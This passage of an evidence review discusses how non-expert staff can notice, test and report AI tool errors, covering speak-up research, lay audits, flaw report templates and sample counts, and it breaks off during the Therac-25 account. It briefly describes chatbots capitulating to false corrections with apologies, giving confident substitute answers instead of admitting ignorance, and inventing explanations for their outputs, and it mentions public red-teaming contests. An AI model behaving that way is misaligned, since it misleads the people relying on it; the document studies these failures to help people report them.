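Early evidence on training was encouraging. Okuyama and colleagues, who searched the literature up to 2012, found two studies in which trainee doctors spoke up more after an intervention and three in which more participants felt able to. But feeling able to speak up is not the same as doing it, and later results have been less consistent.

*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes two simulation studies that reached different conclusions about similar training. In one, Pian-Smith and colleagues taught anaesthetists the two-challenge rule and gave them simulated chances to question surgeons, nurses and fellow anaesthetists. Their behavior improved, but the researchers had told them they would have chances to practise speaking up, and had expected much higher scores as a result. A caseworker gets no such warning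 before an AI error.

In *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015) studied fully qualified anaesthetists attending a compulsory crisis-management course in Boston between 2008 and 2011. They randomly assigned participants to a workshop on speaking up or to a comparison group, and observed them in realistic simulations where the problem came from a surgeon, a nurse or another anaesthetist. The workshop produced no statistically significant change in how they spoke up. The trial could have missed a small effect, but it counts heavily against the idea that a single workshop will make people much more outspoken. Random assignment also makes it better evidence than studies with no comparison group.

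In both studies, the anaesthetists were less likely to speak up to the circulating nurse, who fetches supplies and coordinates the room during an operation. If fear of rank were the only obstacle, the nurse should have been the easiest to question. The review suggests that the anaesthetists did not understand what the nurse's role involved. Staff might similarly be less likely to raise concerns about an AI tool if they don't know who maintains it or what that person could change.

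Newer training studies mostly rely on self-ratings. Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety*, compared two 150-minute sessions for 56 Korean nursing students. Half practised alone in virtual reality, and half discussed written scenarios in small groups. Both halves rated themselves as more likely to speak up afterwards, with no significant difference between them. The discussion students gained more confidence in their clinical decisions. The study had no untrained control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. The two halves also came from different universities.

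Changing work routines may help staff speak up where a lesson does not. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* (2026) tested structured briefings that updated everyone in the room during surgery. Scrub technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating staff found it easier to speak up after the briefings were introduced. Surgical trainees already found it easy. All the averages were high, between 5.8 and 6.3 on a seven-point scale. The study compared operations before and after the change, so other changes over the same period may explain the improvement. Anaesthesia and circulating staff still found it harder to speak up during difficult operations, when a warning may matter most.

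An office with an AI tool could copy the briefing with little effort. If the supervisor began the weekly meeting by asking what the tool got wrong, Dana would be answering a question instead of making a complaint. No trial has shown that this produces more reports, but it addresses two of the obstacles in the surveys, because staff no longer have to interrupt anyone and can see how the supervisor reacts to other people's reports before making their own.

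### What surveys of AI workers add

Surveys about AI at work are newer and mostly weaker than the hospital studies. The survey most relevant to non-expert staff comes from Writer, which sells AI software to businesses and surveyed 2,400 executives and employees in the UK. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 28 percent of employees had seen an AI tool produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behavior internally because they feared retaliation, while 90 percent of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns.

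The contrast is less stark than it looks. If three in ten employees feel unsafe, up to seven in ten may not, and an executive who says that "employees" are comfortable could be thinking of that majority. The survey also measured fear of reporting, and some people who are afraid report anyway. Writer also has a commercial interest in the subject. The result is reasonable evidence that a sizeable minority of office staff are afraid to report AI faults, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

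In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82 percent of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist, and 40 percent cited fear of losing company shares. The figures come from Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, for which a striking number is good publicity. The headline results come without an account of how the agency found its respondents or a sample size, so 82 percent could mean 41 people out of 50.

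The question's wording is also a problem, because it covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. Someone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count towards a headline about safety. The question also asked whether people had ever kept quiet, not how often. Someone who speaks up nine times out of ten has about an 81 percent chance of staying silent at least once in 16 occasions. Even if the 82 percent figure is accurate, the workforce could be fairly outspoken. A manager would learn much more from Bienefeld and Grote's question, which asked about the share of occasions on which crew members kept quiet.

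Interviews give better evidence of why AI workers hold back. Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist at Manchester, interviewed AI engineers and found that they knew and cared about ethical risks but worked in organisations "where raising concerns costs you professionally." She argues in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* that more training for individual engineers will not solve the problem, which agrees with the result of the Boston trial. Her interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but they suggest that technical knowledge alone would not free a caseworker to speak, since engineers have that knowledge and still find that raising concerns hurts them professionally.

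Evidence from the companies building the most advanced AI systems is mostly anecdotal. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report for the US government that found serious safety concerns among lab employees, but this does not show whether they raised those concerns at work. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, has spoken with current and former staff and found that many did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another expected a report to bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. People who agree to talk to such an organisation are more likely than most to be dissatisfied, so these conversations are weak evidence about the typical employee.

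The Initiative (AIWI) has also designed a survey that could give firmer answers. It developed the questions with Coventry University and is inviting employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to respond. The questions cover what stops people from speaking up, which channels they know of and how their employer evaluates concerns. Because the survey is anonymous, outsiders could fill it in, so AIWI controls how people reach it, includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. These precautions make it more credible than the marketing survey, though people with a grievance may still be the most eager to respond. Because the survey is addressed to employees, it may also miss the contract raters and reviewers who see the most model output.

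People inside these companies have repeatedly asked AIWI how to get an expert's opinion on something worrying without revealing confidential information. AIWI set up *Third Opinion* to arrange anonymous exchanges with independent experts for them. So even people who work on frontier AI often want to know whether a concern is sound before they raise it, and a caseworker or nurse is likely to want that at least as much.

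## Experiments on who is believed

Once Dana has told her supervisor about the three summaries, the outcome depends on how the supervisor responds. Researchers study this by giving listeners versions of a message that differ in a detail, such as who sends it or how polite it is, and comparing the responses. The best-known experiments use ordinary business suggestions that involve no AI system and usually no danger to anyone. Many of the listeners are students or other volunteers acting as managers.

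The experiments also differ in what they measure. Some measure whether the listener finds a report credible, others whether the listener would adopt a suggestion, and many only what the listener thinks of the employee afterwards. These outcomes may not match, since a supervisor may believe everything an employee reports and still rate her as difficult at her next appraisal.

### Expertise, and expertise in what

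In 2012 Whiting and colleagues published three laboratory experiments in which people rated the performance of an employee who had spoken up. Across the experiments, the researchers varied the employee's expertise and trustworthiness, the message's timing and positive or negative framing, whether it offered a solution, and whether the organisation's norms favoured speaking up. At least one feature each of the speaker, the message and the setting affected the ratings. Most of the effects were indirect, depending on how much the raters liked the employee, whether the employee seemed to mean well, and whether the message seemed constructive.

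SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychologists, cites these experiments as evidence that managers react better to more expert employees. It also cites work by Howell and colleagues showing an advantage for employees of high status. Staff who are not AI experts can still draw on expertise in their own work. Dana, an experienced caseworker, does this when she tells her supervisor that the form lists a disability on page 3 and the summary leaves it out. If she says instead that the language model has a memory problem, she is guessing about engineering. Whiting and colleagues did not test the effect of switching from a technical diagnosis to an observation about the case file, though the switch fits Fricker's account of when it is fair to doubt a speaker.

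Even so, managers may discount professional knowledge. UT Austin McCombs' *How to Pitch An Idea Your Boss Will Like* describes a survey of employees and managers at two firms by Ethan Burris, a management researcher at the university, and his colleagues. Managers placed 18 percent more value on the ideas of employees who identified strongly with their work unit than on those of other employees. They were 7 percent less receptive to employees who identified strongly with their profession. A nurse who objects to an alert may therefore do better to talk about the ward's patients than about nursing standards, though this is a guess because the survey measured employees' loyalties and not the words they used.

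Brykman and Raver argue in *To speak up effectively or often?* that speaking up frequently helps employees whose contributions are well reasoned, feasible, original and aimed at the organisation's goals, and harms those whose contributions are poor. In *Voice Echoes*, a review of research on what happens after employees speak up, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) report that managers are more likely to endorse contributions they consider high in quality. They also note that managers who already think well of an employee tend to find that employee's comments more constructive. Some of the apparent benefit of quality may therefore come from the manager's existing opinion of the employee.

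If Brykman and Raver are right, the employee and the employer have different interests. In the earlier example, checking all 110 reports was worthwhile for the office even though 98 were wrong, but each false alarm could make the person who raised it less credible. Staff who understand this will hold back weak reports that the office would want to see, unless managers make it clear that a mistaken report will not count against anyone.

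### Being direct without being rude

A direct message is easier to understand, but a manager may find it threatening, and a hint or a question lets everyone save face. *Say it as it is* (Lam, Lee and Sui, 2019) tested whether directness makes managers more or less likely to support an idea, using an experiment and two field studies. In the first of the three studies, managers were more likely to support an idea when the employee stated it directly, according to a summary by the consultancy CMA. SIOP cites the same work as finding that a respectful, friendly tone and a credible speaker also make support more likely.

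In the questionnaire behind these results, being direct means being clear about what the employee wants to improve and hopes will happen. An employee can do this without being blunt. The Ottawa doctors' "messaging" was polite but indirect, as is a note saying that some summaries "look a bit short." Dana could write instead: "Three of this week's summaries left out the applicant's disability. I've attached the forms. Could someone compare the rest of the week's summaries with the forms before we send any refusals?"

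In most experiments on threatened managers, the manager proposes a plan, and an employee then objects to it and offers another. Those experiments cannot show whether managers react badly to the concern itself or to being personally contradicted. Nieberle and Fladerer describe a 2019 study by Krenz and colleagues that separates comments purely about the task, such as saying that the team should review customer evidence first, from comments that open with "I disagree with your proposal." A caseworker who reports an AI fault can often avoid contradicting her supervisor, because the supervisor did not write the software. This is harder if the supervisor chose it.

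It is harder to decide whether staff should propose a solution when they raise a concern. In their review, Nieberle and Fladerer find that managers and colleagues fairly consistently respond well to new suggestions, while the results for warnings are mixed, perhaps because listeners find it harder to see the good intention behind a warning. However, in a 2022 study that the review cites, Burris and colleagues concluded that people respond less well to a message that combines a concern with a new idea than to a message containing only one of them, because they have more to work out.

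This matters for the speaking-up scripts, which tell people to object and propose an alternative. The scripts are for emergencies, where a nurse who objects to one drug has to name another, and a slightly worse reception is acceptable. For a slower problem, the evidence most safely supports making one small request that follows directly from the concern. Burris's work at Texas also found that managers prefer ideas that are easy to carry out. Comparing a week's summaries with the forms is easy, and asking for it doesn't require Dana to say how the tool should work. If she adds four ideas for redesigning the tool, her supervisor has five things to consider and may start with the weakest.

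### When the listener feels threatened

Management researchers distinguish challenging comments, which are meant to change how things are done, from supportive ones, which defend existing practice. A report that an AI tool is failing is nearly always a challenging comment. The Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarises three 2012 studies in which Burris compared managers' responses to the two kinds. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes two larger studies by Troy Smith and colleagues, who measured whether leaders would empower an employee, which roughly means trusting that person with more authority.

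| Study | Participants | Comparison | What happened to employees who challenged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burris, restaurants | 281 store managers and their supervisors | Store managers who mostly challenged or mostly supported | Supervisors more often rated them as poor performers |
| Burris, reading exercise | 45 business students and professionals acting as managers | Written material showing a challenging or a supportive employee | Readers rated them as less loyal, more threatening and poorer performers, and were less likely to accept their ideas |
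| Burris, team exercise | 51 teams of four undergraduates planning a bookshop chain's supplies | Team members' challenging or supportive comments | Leaders endorsed their ideas less and rated their performance lower |
| Smith and colleagues, workplaces | 315 leader–employee pairs in China, surveyed three times in six weeks | Employees' usual behavior | Leaders empowered them less |
| Smith and colleagues, scenario | 528 American adults acting as leaders | Randomly assigned descriptions of an employee | Participants were less willing to empower them |

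Store managers whose restaurants are doing badly have more problems to raise and may also deserve lower ratings, which could explain the restaurant result. That can't explain the scenario experiments, where the researchers decided what the employee had said. The scenarios are artificial, but their results agree with the workplace surveys, so it is reasonable to conclude that challenging a manager often hurts the employee. None of the five studies examined whether the employee was right. A supervisor who spends ten minutes with Dana's forms can judge the forms as well as her attitude, which may reduce the effect.

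Smith and colleagues found one exception in both of their studies. Leaders did not feel threatened by a challenging employee who also did a lot to help them, for example by taking on some of a heavy workload. A good relationship alone may not have the same effect. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* reports that leaders were no more receptive to warnings from employees who felt close to them, and that those employees were no more likely to give warnings. Visible help may show that a critic supports the manager in a way that friendly feelings do not. A contract chat reviewer who has never met the manager reading the reports would struggle to offer such help.

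Some managers also feel threatened more easily than others. Fast, Burris and Bartel reported in 2014 that managers who doubted their ability to manage were less open to employees' ideas and thought less of the people who offered them. These managers can take a suggestion as proof of failure rather than as useful information.

Their work concerned confidence in managing, but the same thing could easily happen with confidence about AI. Many supervisors know no more about how a tool works than their staff do. A supervisor who has spent months recommending the tool may hear Dana's report as a question they can't answer, which is more embarrassing because they are senior to her. Dana can report the problem in a form that needs no technical knowledge from either of them, since anyone in the office can check page 3 against a summary. If her supervisor still seems defensive, she could ask who maintains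 the tool and offer to write to them herself, so that the supervisor doesn't have to defend it.

### When the report has no name on it

Reporting anonymously should help if prejudice is the obstacle, but it may also make the listener suspicious. The experiment that people might cite on this question is no longer usable. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described an experiment in which 83 experienced members of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts, assessed an allegation of false accounting made through either an anonymous or a named channel. The paper suggested that an anonymous whistleblower might be less effective, and it received some news coverage through a publisher's press release.

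The journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), Hunton had generated the data and supplied no evidence that they were valid. His former university had already found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Rose asked for the retraction. The experiment therefore doesn't support its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

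*The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (Guthrie, 2008) reports a separate experiment that does not rely on Hunton's data, though it adapts an earlier version of Hunton and Rose's case. The participants were 47 chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments, and 47 of their deputies. They were realistic participants because 71 percent of companies in one survey made the chief audit executive responsible for following up anonymous allegations. Each participant read a report of false accounting from either an anonymous or a named source, rated its credibility and decided how many resources to devote to investigating it.

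Participants found the anonymous report less credible but did not assign significantly different resources to it. Their comments suggested that they had deliberately put their doubts aside and meant to investigate fully, as a listener following the rule for checking would. Real auditors may be less generous, because participants were spending imaginary money and knew what a conscientious auditor ought to do. The result on credibility is therefore more trustworthy than the result on resources.

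Guthrie also contrasted these auditors with the audit committee members in Hunton and Rose's earlier version, who had supposedly spent less on anonymous allegations. Because Hunton's data are in doubt, there is no longer good reason to think that committee members are less diligent than auditors.

The experiment also varied how the wrongdoing was done, which bears more closely on AI. In half the versions, the wrongdoer had exploited a serious weakness in financial controls that the auditors had already evaluated, and in the other half had got around the controls. Auditors found the allegation less credible when it implied that they had missed a weakness. *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) reports the same pattern among 79 chief audit executives and deputies, who nevertheless assigned more resources to investigating those allegations.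 Guthrie's larger group had shown no significant difference in resources.

By analogy, a manager who approved an AI tool may find it easier to believe that a colleague misused it than that the approval process missed a fault. A report of a fault should therefore go, or at least be copied, to someone who did not approve the tool. If the reporter wants to stay anonymous, attaching the form and the summary would give the reader more to judge the report by than the missing name.

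### Colleagues who keep a concern alive

Dana can choose her words, evidence and request, but she can't change her rank or make her supervisor more confident, and a good report may still fail the first time. In *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno observed a healthcare team with members from several professions for 31 months and tracked what happened to 208 ideas that people raised with those who had more authority. Most were rejected on the spot, but 49 that had seemed to be rejected were later put into practice because other team members helped keep them alive.

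So at least 24 percent of the rejected ideas eventually succeeded. The share could be as high as 47 percent if only a bare majority of the 208 were rejected at first. This was a field observation of one team, not an experiment, so it can't show how much difference the colleagues made. They may have backed the ideas that were best to begin with. Still, it is good evidence that ideas rejected at first often succeed later.

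An employee whose concern is rejected may give up too soon without help. Nieberle and Fladerer cite studies in which people who got a negative response then valued their own contribution less. They also suggest that a manager's rejection can lower the speaker's status among colleagues, which would make the next attempt harder. If a colleague raises the concern again at a later meeting, the first speaker no longer looks like the only person with a complaint.

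The most useful ally for Dana is a colleague who has found the same omission in their own files, because that adds evidence as well as support. A senior caseworker, or someone in IT who can open the tool's logs, would also bring some of the standing Dana lacks. Adam Hart got this kind of help only because a physician happened to overhear the argument about the sepsis alert, but Dana can ask for it in advance.

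Waiting for support can harm people in a way that the healthcare study doesn't measure. An idea for improving a clinic can still be useful after a year of neglect, but an applicant whom the office wrongly refuses this week may miss the rent. If the office is about to send refusals, Dana should take the concern to someone more senior the same day and look for allies afterwards.

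## What untrained observers notice, and how to record it

Dana's case depends on her having read three summaries correctly. If untrained people usually miss AI faults, or often report faults that don't exist, helping them speak up would mostly produce noise. Some researchers have collected cases in which ordinary users exposed a fault that specialists had overlooked. Others have planted errors in an AI system's output and counted how many people caught them. The collected cases make lay observers look very good, partly because they leave out the faults that users missed. The experiments make lay observers look worse, and often experts too.

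### Faults that users found first

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people noticed harmful behavior while using a system for their own purposes and then looked into it. In one, a researcher posted a picture on Twitter of himself with a Black colleague, and the site's automatic cropping cut the colleague out. Other users tested the cropping with their own pictures and checked each other's results. Few of them knew much about such algorithms, and Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

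Shen and colleagues also describe a product team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. The team learned that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches only once people were using it. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning can notice this kind of error if they look at pictures of mosques and care what the captions say.

These cases can't show how often users succeed. The researchers began with well-known examples and found the rest through news and social media, where a fault nobody noticed would never appear. Several of the "everyday users" were specialists, including a programmer, a computer engineer and a researcher who studies bias in algorithms.

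People without technical training can also investigate a system methodically with the right tool. For *End-User Audits*, Lam and colleagues built IndieLabel, which lets a user examine Perspective API, software that scores how toxic online comments are. The user rates a few comments. IndieLabel then predicts how that person would rate the rest and picks out the topics where the predictions differ most from the software's scores. Seventeen non-technical people used it to write audit reports. According to Stanford HAI, lay users found the same problems that technical experts had found, and others that nobody had flagged. But they relied on IndieLabel for the statistics, and a caseworker has no such tool. A disagreement between one user and the software also isn't always a fault in the software, because people differ about what is toxic.

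In autumn 2023, 52 students and staff at an American university entered a contest to draw biased answers from chatbots and image generators. In *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, Guo, Venkit and colleagues ran versions of 66 of the winning and losing entries 20 times each on nine language models, and reproduced the bias in 53 (80 percent). The test was easy to pass. If an entry asked for a story or other free text, one biased answer from any of the nine models was enough. If it asked for a choice, one model had to favour the same option in more than 70 percent of runs. Many of the reported biases might have been harder to reproduce on the system the entrant was using.

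The entrants relied on what they knew about people and the world rather than on the most technical attacks that specialists use. One, who had a master's degree in religious studies, recommended "asking it about something that you know a lot about." About half of the nine entrants whom Guo and colleagues interviewed worked or studied in computing, so this was not a purely lay group. Still, professional testers may lack the sort of knowledge the entrants relied on. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who *red team* language models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. None had worked on this with an expert from outside computer science.

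We have learned less from larger public tests than their size suggests. At a hacker convention in 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight chatbots misbehave. ITPro Today reports that the chatbots of the time were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into false statements. In autumn 2024 the US government's standards agency opened a similar test to any adult living in the country, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes this test as a way to recruit testers with many kinds of knowledge, but does not report whether the specialists did better than the rest.

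NIST (2025) allows a rough comparison between users and experts. Ordinary people used three AI applications to plan a trip, plan a meal or read about a television series, then filled in a questionnaire. Expert annotators separately judged the conversations. NIST converted both sets of answers into example risk scores out of 10. The travel planner scored 1.7 from users and 3.1 from annotators, and the meal planner scored 2.0 and 3.6. Only the television application got a higher risk score from users (5.0 against 3.6), because they found it unhelpful and incomplete. Users gave it a risk score of zero for revealing spoilers, which it was supposed to avoid. The two groups answered different questions, so the scores are not a clean test of who notices more, but they suggest that users notice when a tool fails to help them more readily than when it breaks a rule.

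### Which errors people miss

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly produced by an AI, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures, so they knew which were wrong.

| The "AI" figure | Workers who judged it correctly |
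| --- | --- |
| Wrong, with a mistake such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Wrong, taken from another year or category in the same table | 77% |
| Wrong under rules printed on the screen | 31% |
| Right, but only a specialist would know why | 21% |

People caught most errors they could find by comparing two numbers, but missed most that required applying a concept, even with the rules in front of them. In the last row, 79 percent raised a false alarm. The chance of a bonus made no clear difference, so telling staff to be more careful may not help much.

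The error Dana reported is easier to spot because the form lists a disability and the summary doesn't. If the tool had applied the wrong income rule, an experienced caseworker could have caught it, but a temp probably couldn't have.

Faults that show up only across many cases are even harder to notice. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes an experiment in which people looked at pictures used to teach an AI to recognise emotions. All the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones Black, and most participants did not notice. They had the pictures in front of them, whereas a caseworker sees only her own files, a few at a time. She might handle every one correctly without realising that the tool treats one group worse than another. A shared log of errors would make such a pattern easier to see.

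Good writing also makes mistakes harder to notice. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers struggled to detect contradictions and subtle bias in fluent text, and tended to fill in the gaps themselves. When a chatbot lacked the information, it often gave related information instead of saying so, and the evaluators rarely reported this. In *But it sounded confident*, 27 percent of participants thought a chatbot's wrong advice about chest pain was accurate, and 30 percent rejected accurate advice about a child with a high fever.

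### Experts follow wrong advice too

Automation bias also affects people who know the subject well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. These results show how strongly advice can sway a radiologist, but they don't predict how many errors a hospital should expect, because a real product might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

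Training in AI does not seem to prevent people from being misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT answers contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose answers did not. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The West Point participants were less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but a background in AI made no significant difference.

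Familiarity with the task may matter more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, specialists did tasks similar to those in their jobs. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The studies are few and mixed, but the pattern fits the hotline workers in Allegheny County, who noticed real risks that the displayed scores did not reflect.

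Even specialists make many mistakes when checking AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. They rejected 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs. By the arithmetic used earlier for Dana's office, a complaint from one of these experts multiplies the odds of a fault by 4.4, which would raise a 2 percent base rate to about 8 percent. So an investigator who expects near-certainty from non-expert staff expects more than trained reviewers can offer.

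*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Dana could do this by reading the form before the summary. Doing so for every file would defeat the purpose of the summaries, so she might do it for only five a week. Telling people that the AI makes mistakes may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of people who had been warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 82 percent of the others. In the emissions experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

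A second reader also helps. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that individual annotators checking medical answers were likely to miss factual errors that an adjudicator later confirmed. So if a colleague reads a summary and sees nothing wrong, that is only weak evidence that Dana is mistaken. Dana would do better to show the colleague the exact line on the form and ask whether the summary mentions it.

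### What to write down

A flaw report is a structured description of an AI fault that lets someone else check it. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard template. According to Stanford HAI, the template borrows common elements from reports of software security problems, which help the recipient reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. A non-expert can supply the essentials without knowing anything about the system's design.

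Suppose that Ruth answers calls for a health helpline, and an AI assistant drafts replies for her to read out. A caller asks about paracetamol, and the draft gives a daily limit that she knows is too high. Her report might look like this:

| Field | Why it matters | What Ruth writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and version | Other versions may behave differently | Call assistant, in the web browser. No version number on screen. |
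| Date and time | Engineers can find the right logs and see what changed | Tuesday 6 October 2026, first seen at 14:10. Tests from 15:00 to 15:40. |
| Exact input | A small change in wording can change the answer | "How many 500 mg paracetamol tablets can an adult take in 24 hours?" |
| Exact output | A paraphrase may lose the error | "An adult can take up to 12 tablets in 24 hours." |
| Expected behavior | The reader needs something to judge the answer by | No more than 8. Helpline dosing sheet, page 2. |
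| Harm, and who is affected | This decides how urgent the report is | Any adult caller who follows the answer could take an overdose. I gave this caller the correct limit. |
| How often | One bad answer and a regular fault need different responses | 12 tablets in 3 of 20 fresh tries. The other 17 said 8. |

Ruth doesn't know the version, and she says so instead of guessing. The date partly makes up for the missing version if the provider updates the system silently, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports happens with Perspective API. The exact input should include any earlier messages in the conversation and any document the assistant was reading, because these can affect the answer. Copying the text is safer than retyping it.

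Staff can easily fill in the expected behavior when they have a dosing sheet. When their only evidence is a feeling, as it was for the testers who thought an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed slightly off, it helps to put last month's answer to the same question beside today's. A form should not require staff to give the right answer. When Beck and colleagues made workers correct every figure they rejected, the workers rejected fewer wrong figures. They also rejected fewer right ones, so overall accuracy did not suffer, but a helpline would probably prefer a few more false alarms about doses to a missed overdose. Ruth should be able to write "I'm not sure of the limit, but this contradicts page 2."

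Ruth should also separate what she saw from what she inferred. She saw the number 12 on her screen. She may suspect that the assistant is using the limit for a weaker tablet, which could be a helpful lead, but she didn't see that happen. If she writes "the assistant confuses tablet strengths" and an engineer shows that it doesn't, her whole report may look wrong. She can avoid this by putting her suspicion on a separate line, labeled "My guess, which I can't check." Claims about scale need the same care, because three bad answers in a test don't show that three callers took too much.

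Employers' forms do not always collect the most useful facts. ServiceNow's *Report an AI case form* (2026) describes a form that companies can use to collect anonymous reports about AI. The reporter has to choose from 12 types of problem, including data poisoning and model extraction, which are causes or attacks that a helpline worker could hardly recognise. The form has no separate fields for the version, the exact output or how often the problem occurs, so the reporter has to put these in the description. To protect anonymity, the form deletes every character in the description except letters, digits and four symbols, so "3/20 tries" would become "320tries". Writing "3 of 20" would be safer because the result, "3of20", can still be understood.

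### How many tries are enough

After the call, Ruth opened 20 new chats and asked the same question once in each. She used new chats because an assistant takes earlier messages into account, so asking 20 times in one conversation would not have given her 20 separate results. She decided on 20 before she began, and counted every try. She left the original bad answer out of the count because it had prompted the test, and including it would have made the fault look more common than it was.

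Three failures in 20 is 15 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent. If it were below 3 percent, three or more failures would turn up less than once in 40 such tests, and three or fewer would be just as rare if it were above 38 percent. For a helpline that gets 400 questions like this a month, that means anywhere from 12 to about 150 wrong answers. Even 12 would justify warning staff the same day.

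Rare faults are much harder to find. If a fault occurs in a share *r* of chats, the chance of not seeing it in *n* tries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a fault in 2 percent of chats, that chance is 67 percent with 20 tries and 36 percent with 50. It takes about 149 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the IT department replies that it tested the assistant and found nothing wrong, Ruth should ask how many times. Running 149 tries by hand would take her most of a day, so the vendor should do it, since it can automate the tries once Ruth has supplied the exact question.

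Counting also helps when staff suspect that an update has made answers worse. Suppose Ruth asked a question about ibuprofen 20 times in September and got 2 bad answers, then asked it 20 times after an update and got 9. If the update had changed nothing, a difference at least this large in either direction would happen only about 3 times in 100 (p is about 0.03). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this does not prove the update was responsible, because someone may have edited the dosing sheet in the same week. If she tested ten questions, she should report all ten results, because even with no real change there could be up to a one-in-four chance that at least one would show a difference this striking.

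### Why the assistant's own explanation is weak evidence

The assistant may not be able to explain correctly why it said 12. If asked, it will probably give a sensible-sounding reason, perhaps that it used an outdated guideline. But it writes that explanation the same way it wrote the dose, by producing likely text, and it may have no access to the logs or settings that would show what happened. It may give another reason if asked again in a new chat.

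A chatbot's apology isn't evidence of an error either. One entrant in the university contest deliberately told a chatbot that a true statement was wrong, and it apologised. Ruth could get an apology for the correct limit of 8 in the same way.

Explanations can also mislead readers. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, giving clinicians reasons for an AI's recommendation doesn't reliably reduce automation bias, and sometimes makes them trust a wrong recommendation more. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which explanations did reduce over-reliance, but only when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. If the assistant names a guideline, Ruth can look it up, and what she finds there is evidence. The explanation itself belongs under "exact output" because it is also text the assistant wrote.

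### Testing without breaking the rules

A careless test can cause harm or give an employer a reason to discipline the reporter. Stanford HAI reports that many AI companies use legal restrictions to discourage outsiders from probing their models. Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or ban their accounts, and in return they expect testers to protect privacy and not harm users. Such a promise may not cover a company's own employees.

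Ruth's 20 questions were safe because she used her own login, asked the assistant something she asks it every day, and sent none of the answers to a caller. She should get permission before running hundreds of tests, trying to get around a safety filter, or opening records she doesn't need for her work. She should also not paste a caller's details into a public chatbot to see whether it does better, because that misuse of AI would be more serious than many of the faults she might report.

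Staff can usually demonstrate a fault with invented data. NIST tested whether people could make an application reveal protected information by having them try to extract television spoilers, which stood in for personal and confidential data. If her office allows test cases, Dana could make up an applicant whose form lists a disability on page 3 and run that form through the tool. If the fault appears only with a real file, she can report the case number and the time, and leave the file where it is for someone with the right access to open. Any screenshot needs the name, address and date of birth covered before she shares it.

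### The radiation machine in Tyler, Texas

Careful observation by staff mattered long before chatbots. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes what happened at a cancer centre in Tyler on 21 March 1986. While preparing a patient for his ninth treatment, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading far below the dose she had requested. The machine often paused for minor reasons, so she pressed the key to continue.

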